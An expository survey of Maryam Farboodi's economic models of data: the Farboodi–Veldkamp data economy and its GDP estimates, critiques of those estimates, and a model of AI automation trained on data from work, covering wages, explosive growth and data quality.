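To study welfare, Farboodi and Veldkamp add households that buy the goods and receive the firms' profits. They find that the steady state is efficient, even though data is non-rival and the economy has a feedback loop. The loop runs inside each firm, and a firm gets the full value of the data it produces, either by using it or by selling it. A government planner could not do better, because it too could obtain data only by producing goods.

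This changes when firms use data to take customers from one another, for instance through targeted advertising. The authors represent this as

quality = maximum − own squared error + b × average squared error of all firms,

where b lies between 0 and 1. (The 2026 version prints a minus sign before b, but its explanation only works with the plus sign in the 2024 version.) Suppose b is 0.6 and better data cuts every firm's squared error by 0.05. Each firm gains 0.05 from its own forecasts and loses 0.03 because its rivals have improved, so the net gain is only 0.02. When a firm decides how much to produce, however, it counts the full 0.05, because it is too small to affect the average. Firms therefore invest too much in capital and generate too much data. If b is 1, data has no social value at all.

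The efficiency result is a poor argument against privacy laws, because households in the model do not mind giving up their data. The result also assumes that no firm is large enough to influence prices. A monopolist could use data to charge customers different prices, which is the subject of a 2024 working paper by Farboodi, Nima Haghpanah and Ali Shourideh, "Price Discrimination: Who Benefits from the Data?"

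### How much output GDP may miss

Farboodi and Veldkamp fit the model to the United States from 2003 to 2018. They measure the stock of knowledge by comparing public companies' sales forecasts with their actual sales. According to the 2024 appendix, the average squared error fell from about 9 percent to 4 percent in the first ten years. The authors also feed in official figures for capital and inflation, and estimate adjustment costs from the relation between firms' research spending and their market value. They then choose the three remaining parameters, which set the price level and the link between forecasts and quality, to match three facts:

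- the path of real GDP;
- an official estimate that American firms invested $72 billion in their own data in 2003;
- an experiment in which a rise of one percentage point in uncertainty led firms to cut investment by 7.5 percent.

The estimate of what customers paid in data each year is how much less firms would have been worth without that year's new data. It implies that counting these payments would have raised measured GDP by 3 to 6 percent, with the gap roughly doubling over the period. If firms had had no data, GDP would have been 12 percent lower in 2003 and 22 percent lower in 2018. With infinite data, it would have been almost 30 percent higher in 2003 but only 12 percent higher in 2018, because firms had already made many of the possible gains.

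The range of 3 to 6 percent describes change over time, and the margin of error would be wider. In 2003, one year's use of the new data accounted for only about a tenth of its total value. The rest came from future use, so the early estimates depend heavily on the discount rate. Later estimates, when data is abundant, depend on it less. Doubling the interest rate partway through the period changes the result by less than 1 percent of GDP. The adjustment cost matters more. When Farboodi and Veldkamp held it constant in the 2024 appendix, they got values 50 to 100 percent higher, which would put the 2018 figure at roughly 9 to 12 percent of GDP. They say this makes their main estimate conservative, but it also shows how uncertain the estimate is.

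The depreciation rate also has a large effect. The 2026 version says that an accounting rate of 6.6 percent a year would value data about 50 percent too low, while the 2024 version said too high. Both versions describe the estimate at the accounting rate as starting below the main estimate, so "too low" is probably right. The 2026 version also cites a different accounting rate for data, 30 percent, without explaining the difference.

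The authors acknowledge that the official figure for 2003 is an unreliable starting point. It is based on what firms spend on data, and they equate the $72 billion with 0.25 percent of GDP when it was closer to 0.6 percent. The starting figure has little effect on the later results, however. When they halved the target to 0.125 percent and refitted the model, the 2018 estimate was 5.8 percent, and when they raised it to 1 percent, the estimate was just under 5 percent.

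Forecast errors could also have fallen for reasons unrelated to data. Steadier sales would have been easier to predict, but Farboodi and Veldkamp find that the firms' earnings became more volatile, so they may be underestimating the growth of data. They also consider whether better software reduced the errors, and respond that they define a unit of data by the precision it adds, regardless of how many bits it takes. This definition works for valuing a firm's knowledge but less well for measuring barter, because when a company forecasts better after buying better software, its customers have not given it any more data.

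A further check compares the model's predictions of how much data firms would accumulate with actual forecasts. In the model, precision rose from 4 to 11, somewhat more than the doubling in the actual forecasts. This supports the model's account of how data accumulates but does not test the dollar value of the data.

*The Missing Value of Data* (Bhutani, Ordoñez and Veldkamp, 2026) uses a similar method but gets a much smaller estimate than Farboodi and Veldkamp do. It puts the missing value at about 1.5 percent of GDP, with little change over two decades. That figure counts the data twice, once as investment by firms and once as consumption that households received in exchange for their data. Farboodi and Veldkamp count it once, so the comparable figure is about 0.75 percent. Different depreciation rates probably explain much of the gap. In the later paper, data loses 75 to 80 percent of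 its value in a year, so a year's new data is worth little beyond its immediate use.

John Fernald of INSEAD, whose productivity series supplied ρ and σ², thinks even 0.75 percent is too high. In *Comment on "The Missing Value of Data"* (Fernald, 2026), he argues that the later paper attributes to firms' private data knowledge that was already public. For instance, companies issued most of their 2008 forecasts in the first quarter, when news of the downturn was already widespread. He would reduce the figure to about 0.5 percent. Farboodi and Veldkamp make no deduction for public information, so the objection applies even more strongly to their estimate.

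Fernald also doubts that barter leaves much consumption out of GDP. If a pharmacy gives loyalty-card holders two $10 bottles of shampoo for $10, it gets their data, and the statistics correctly record two bottles at $5 each. This is a good objection to the claim that ordinary sales include a hidden payment in data, but it is weaker for free apps, where Fernald agrees that official figures miss large benefits to consumers. He also considers better forecasting a minor use of data, since Google's data is valuable mainly for other reasons. He cites an official estimate that American firms' uncounted investment in databases, for all uses, was about 3 percent of GDP in 2022. That is close to the low end of Farboodi and Veldkamp's range, but it measures what firms spent on their databases, which could be far more or less than the data was worth.

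## Automation by AI trained on data from work

Data that improves a forecast loses its value as the forecast nears perfection. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) study a different use of data, training AI to do people's work. They ask how many tasks AI will take over if every completed task adds to its training data. In their model, AI can end up doing nearly all tasks, but automating the last ones may take a very long time. The paper came out in June as an NBER working paper and lists all three authors at MIT. It opens with warnings of mass job losses, including one from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

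### How work turns into training data

The economy in the model makes one final good out of many tasks, and either labor or capital can do each of them. Capital here means AI systems and the machines they run on, including robots. Workers are equally productive at every task, but the productivity of capital in task i is

f_i × D_i^η.

D_i is the stock of data about the task. The factor f_i measures how useful that data is, so it is high for tasks where results are easy to check and low for long procedures with little feedback along the way. The exponent η, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the returns to data diminish. If η is 0.5, four times as much data doubles productivity. Each unit of a task adds one unit of data, whether a person or a machine does the work, and the data never depreciates.

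Firms use capital or labor for each task, whichever is cheaper. The automation boundary is the task that separates those done by capital from those done by labor. Its position depends on wages and the cost of capital as well as technology, so workers may still do a task that AI can do.

The results also depend on σ, the elasticity of substitution across tasks. In the model of the data economy, σ was a variance. If σ is below 1, tasks are gross complements, and a shortage of one limits what the rest can contribute. If σ is above 1, they are gross substitutes, and the economy can largely replace other tasks with those that become cheap.

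### When automation stops short

The dividing line is σ = 1/η. Below it, capital eventually takes over every task. The data stocks of any two tasks settle at a fixed ratio, (f_i/f_j)^(σ/(1−ση)). The table shows this ratio when η = 0.5, so the dividing line is σ = 2, and data is twice as useful in one task as in the other.

| σ | Ratio of data stocks | Ratio of capital's productivity |
|---|---|---|
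| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 64 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 275 billion | 1 million |

At σ = 0.5, the economy needs both tasks, so firms put more capital into the less productive one and its data does not fall far behind. At σ = 1.5, they favor the more productive task, which then gains data faster, but diminishing returns stop the gap from widening forever. Even an enormous gap does not save the lagging task from automation, because capital keeps improving there too and one day undercuts labor. (The paper includes σ = 1/η in this result, but the formula then divides by zero, and the proof works only if data is equally useful in all tasks.)

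Above the line, the gap can widen indefinitely, because the leading tasks attract capital, which generates more data about them and so attracts more capital. Automation then stays partial if tasks differ enough in f. When tasks are ranked from highest f to lowest, each task beyond some point must have an f less than (σ−1)/σ times the average f of the tasks before it. With σ = 3, that fraction is two-thirds. If f falls in a straight line from 1 to just above 0, every task in the second half of the ranking meets the condition. Capital then never does much more than half of the tasks, unless it did more at the start. Automation can even decline, because capital becomes so valuable in the leading tasks that firms stop using it in marginal ones.

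Farboodi and her coauthors do not estimate σ or η, so the model does not show which side of the line a real economy is on. Their simulations use η = 0.2, which puts the line at σ = 5, so automation would stall only if tasks were very close substitutes.

### Why wages can stop growing

In this model, complementarity protects workers only temporarily. Economists often expect it to protect them because, as machines make some things cheap, whatever only people can do becomes more valuable. In the model, however, labor "trains its own replacement", as Farboodi and colleagues put it, because the economy does more of the lagging tasks, and doing them generates the data that lets capital take them over.

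The simplest case has identical tasks, one unit of labor and one of capital, with the productivity of labor set at 1. The model's equations then give:

| Productivity of capital | Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 90% | 10 | 1 |
| 99 | 99% | 100 | 1 |

Output grows fiftyfold, but the wage stays the same. Cheap output from the automated tasks makes labor more valuable, but workers crowding into fewer tasks offsets this gain. When tasks differ, wages can rise for a while before they level off.

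If automation stays partial, only workers do some of the tasks, and wages grow without limit, though more slowly than output. With σ = 3 and a fixed boundary, output has to grow eightfold for the wage to double, so labor's share of income still shrinks toward zero.

### Why the last tasks take so long

When the capital stock is fixed and σ is below the dividing line, labor's share of tasks eventually falls in proportion to t^(−η/(1−η)), where t is time. The share halves each time t doubles if η = 0.5, and each time t grows sixteenfold if η = 0.2. Labor's share is roughly inversely proportional to the productivity of capital, and each further gain in productivity takes more data than the last because of diminishing returns.

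Automation can be fast at first. In one simulation with η = 0.2, it slows markedly only after capital has taken over about 95 percent of tasks. AI could do the remaining tasks, but chips and machines are in limited supply and earn more elsewhere.

### How automation spreads from task to task

In the model so far, data about a task helps only with that task. Farboodi and colleagues then let it help with other tasks too. Data on writing emails, for example, might improve AI copywriting but not AI driving. They prove that capital takes over every task, whatever the values of σ and η, if data from each task helps with every other, either directly or through a chain of tasks of limited length, and the links are not vanishingly weak.

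Suppose a neglected task gets 1 percent as much effective data as the leading task. If η is 0.5 and data is equally useful in both, capital is a tenth as productive in the neglected task as in the leading one. This ratio stays constant, so capital improves without limit and eventually undercuts labor in both tasks.

Wages level off under full automation, so these spillovers rule out lasting wage growth. Such growth requires tasks that are close substitutes but partly cut off from one another's data. How far they are cut off is an empirical question. A single language model can answer questions on topics from computer security to business ethics, which suggests wide spillovers. But the paper also cites experiments in which training a model further on one kind of task had mixed effects on its performance on others.

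Weak links can still delay automation for a long time. Farboodi and colleagues describe a core of data-rich tasks, such as coding, with only weak spillovers to the rest of the economy. Firms start using capital outside the core once its productivity there passes a threshold. If the core is half of all tasks and there is as much capital as labor, the threshold is C^((σ−1)/σ), where C is the productivity of capital in the core and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Progress in the core raises this threshold only when tasks are substitutes (σ > 1). At σ = 2, a rise in C from 4 to 16 doubles the threshold from 2 to 4, because chips become worth more in coding than anywhere else. At σ = 0.5, the same rise cuts the threshold from 1/4 to 1/16, because cheap software makes everything else relatively scarcer.

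### Why the market collects the wrong data

In the model of the data economy, a firm owns its data and can sell it, and the market outcome is efficient unless firms use data against their rivals. In the automation model, everyone can use all data for free, and firms don't consider how their data benefits others when they decide what to produce.

To assess the resulting loss, Farboodi and colleagues compare the market with a planner who maximizes output over time. They simplify the economy to two groups of tasks, one with more data than the other, and leave out labor. The market is efficient only if σ equals 1/η. At that value, an extra unit of data raises productivity more in the data-poor group, but the data-rich group has more capital to benefit from it, and the two effects cancel. If σ is below 1/η, the planner would at first put more capital into the data-poor group than the market does,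 to remove the bottleneck sooner. If σ is above 1/η, the planner would put more into the data-rich group.

In a simulation that reintroduces labor, with σ below the threshold, the planner automates faster than the market. This doesn't show that faster automation would help workers, because the planner's objective ignores who receives the output. The size of the inefficiency also depends on the assumption that data is free. Companies that record their own employees' work for training can keep the recordings or charge for them, which gives these companies a reason to take the recordings' value into account.

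### How growth becomes explosive

With a fixed capital stock, growth slows as the returns to data diminish. Farboodi and colleagues next let households save, so output adds to capital as well as data. For this step, they assume that all tasks are identical and there are no spillovers.

Capital and data then grow roughly in proportion. Output is about D^η times capital, so data grows at a rate proportional to D^η, which rises as data accumulates. If η = 0.5 and data grows by 10 percent a year when the stock is 1, the first quadrupling takes 10 years, the second 5 and the third 2.5. Infinitely many quadruplings fit into 20 years, so output becomes infinite after 20 years.

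Neither capital nor data could do this alone. Even if tasks are complements and capital wears out quickly, output still explodes while wages level off. The model has a single household that receives both wages and capital income, so it cannot show how this would affect people who own capital differently from people who do not.

Infinite output is impossible, so the sensible reading is that growth speeds up until it hits a constraint the model leaves out. Ioana Marinescu and Konrad Kording include such a constraint in their model, which splits the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical sector. Output and wages level off even as AI grows without limit, according to empiricrafting's *Ioana Marinescu on insuring workers*. In Farboodi's model, capital can replace workers in physical tasks too, and no input, such as land or energy, is in fixed supply.

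### Why data has no ceiling in this model

In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model of the data economy, data alone cannot sustain endless growth. The automation model produces explosive growth, mainly because it turns errors into output differently. Suppose more data cuts an AI system's error rate from 2 percent to 1 percent, and later from 0.02 percent to 0.01 percent. In the data economy model, quality has a maximum, so the second improvement is worth almost nothing. In the automation model, each improvement can double productivity.

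Farboodi and colleagues base this on scaling laws, the finding that a language model's statistical loss, a measure of its errors, falls as a power of the amount of training data. They assume that productivity is one divided by the loss, perhaps raised to some power, and call this assumption "substantial". It implies that perfect performance would allow infinite output, one of the two conditions for endless growth that Farboodi and Veldkamp had found implausible. This still looks implausible for many jobs. An AI system that makes no mistakes in a company's accounts is worth more than one that makes a few, but not infinitely more. If productivity had a ceiling, saving could still produce steady growth, but growth would not explode.

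The models also differ in how long data lasts. What a forecaster is trying to predict changes, so old data becomes less useful. Farboodi and colleagues treat each task as fixed, so an AI system that has learned it can always do it. This assumption is reasonable for folding laundry but less so for preparing tax returns, where the rules change. Data depreciation would matter a great deal when capital is fixed. In the simple case with identical tasks, η = 0.5 and one unit each of labor and capital, losing 10 percent of the data each period would stop automation at about 92 percent of tasks. The explosion could still happen despite depreciation if the economy began with enough data and capital. The equation for the simulations in the paper's appendix includes depreciation, although the main text rules it out.

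### Other sources of data, and new tasks

Ordinary production is only one source of training data. AI companies also hire lawyers, doctors and bankers to produce examples. Farboodi and colleagues see the need for this as a temporary "cold start" problem, which ends once AI can do a task well enough for firms to use it. Some systems generate their own training data. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games. Where that works, there can be plenty of data for a task long before anyone automates it commercially, and the amount of work people do on it matters little.

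Better algorithms and more computing power also improve AI. In the model, they only make capital cheaper, equally for all tasks, so data alone determines which tasks are automated first. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a 2026 paper by Carollo, Crane and other Federal Reserve staff, cites an estimate that algorithmic improvements make AI models three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a falling cost of capital could considerably shorten the long tail of unautomated tasks.

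The main model also has a fixed list of tasks, whereas in past waves of automation, new kinds of work helped replace the old. Farboodi and colleagues discuss adding new tasks but prove nothing about it. People start with an advantage in a new task because it has no data of its own, but their work produces the data that ends this advantage. If data from similar tasks is good enough, people may never have the advantage. Labor would keep a lasting role only if new tasks appeared faster than AI could learn them.

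The model's labor market is deliberately simple. Workers are interchangeable, move freely between tasks and never become unemployed. A stable average wage in the model therefore does not rule out large losses for people in particular occupations.

### When AI learns from its own output

Another assumption is that a task done by AI produces as much useful data as the same task done by a person. *Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026), a paper on the website of the economist Zhifeng Cai, shows what can happen when AI produces less. In this model, as in the data economy, producers try to hit a moving target. People act on their own observations, while AI combines its observations with the whole historical record. This often makes AI more accurate, but its actions mostly repeat information already in the record.

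Suppose a person and an AI system each make an observation with a precision of 1, and the record has a precision of 3. The person relies entirely on her own observation. The AI system gives its own observation a weight of 1/4, and the information that others can extract from its action falls with the square of that weight, to 1/16. As AI does more of the work, the record gets worse, AI becomes less productive and some work returns to people. In the main simulation, AI's share of production jumps to nearly 100 percent and then settles at about 70 percent.

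The 70 percent figure deserves little weight. It depends on an estimate that AI's own observations are only 8 percent as precise as a person's. That estimate comes from a 2023 experiment in which each generation of a model learned only from the previous generation's output, and developers don't need to train their products that way. AI models have kept improving as AI-generated text and images have spread. The same paper covers the opposite case, in which AI produces better data than people do, as in self-play in Go, and adoption leads to more adoption.

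Farboodi's results still depend on whether AI output adds to the stock of data. If it added nothing, a task would stop generating data once capital took it over, and the explosion would not happen. The policy advice would also change. *Generative AI and Data Quality* supports a tax on AI use in a competitive market to protect the data, whereas Farboodi's planner would automate faster in the case she and her coauthors simulated with labor.

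### AI progress and jobs so far

Carollo and colleagues, who finished most of their analysis in June 2026, found rapid progress in AI. Models could complete longer and longer software tasks, and AI tools seemed to be speeding up research, as in the apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Investment in data centers had climbed sharply. But the effects on the labor market were small and mixed, with some signs of harm to people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. The effect on national productivity also appeared small, and most firms used AI lightly or not at all.

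This pattern fits the distinction in Farboodi's model between what AI can do and what is worth automating. It also fits the simpler explanation that firms take years to reorganize around a new technology. The boom in data centers makes a fixed capital stock a poor description of the present, so the version of the model with saving is a better guide than the slow power law. But the model does not predict when changes will happen, and Farboodi and colleagues have not fitted it to data. Small effects on jobs in 2026 are compatible with every long-run outcome it allows.

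### Public statements on AI

Farboodi has said little about AI outside her papers. In the interview with Chicago Booth, she said that "AI uses big data to make predictions and provide actionable insights" into the markets that determine the quality and price of products. That description is closer to her earlier research than to the automation model.

She took the same view of data in a talk at an SNS seminar in Stockholm on May 17, 2022 (*After Work Seminar on the Value of Big Data*, 2022). In her slides, *The Big Data Revolution*, Farboodi (2022) described the purpose of data as "prediction". She also argued that cloud computing helps startups because they can rent what they once had to build. She listed anticompetitive behavior by the large technology firms that supply cloud computing as a concern, and called for well-designed and regulated markets for data.

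She does not appear to have published a view on AI safety or governance.
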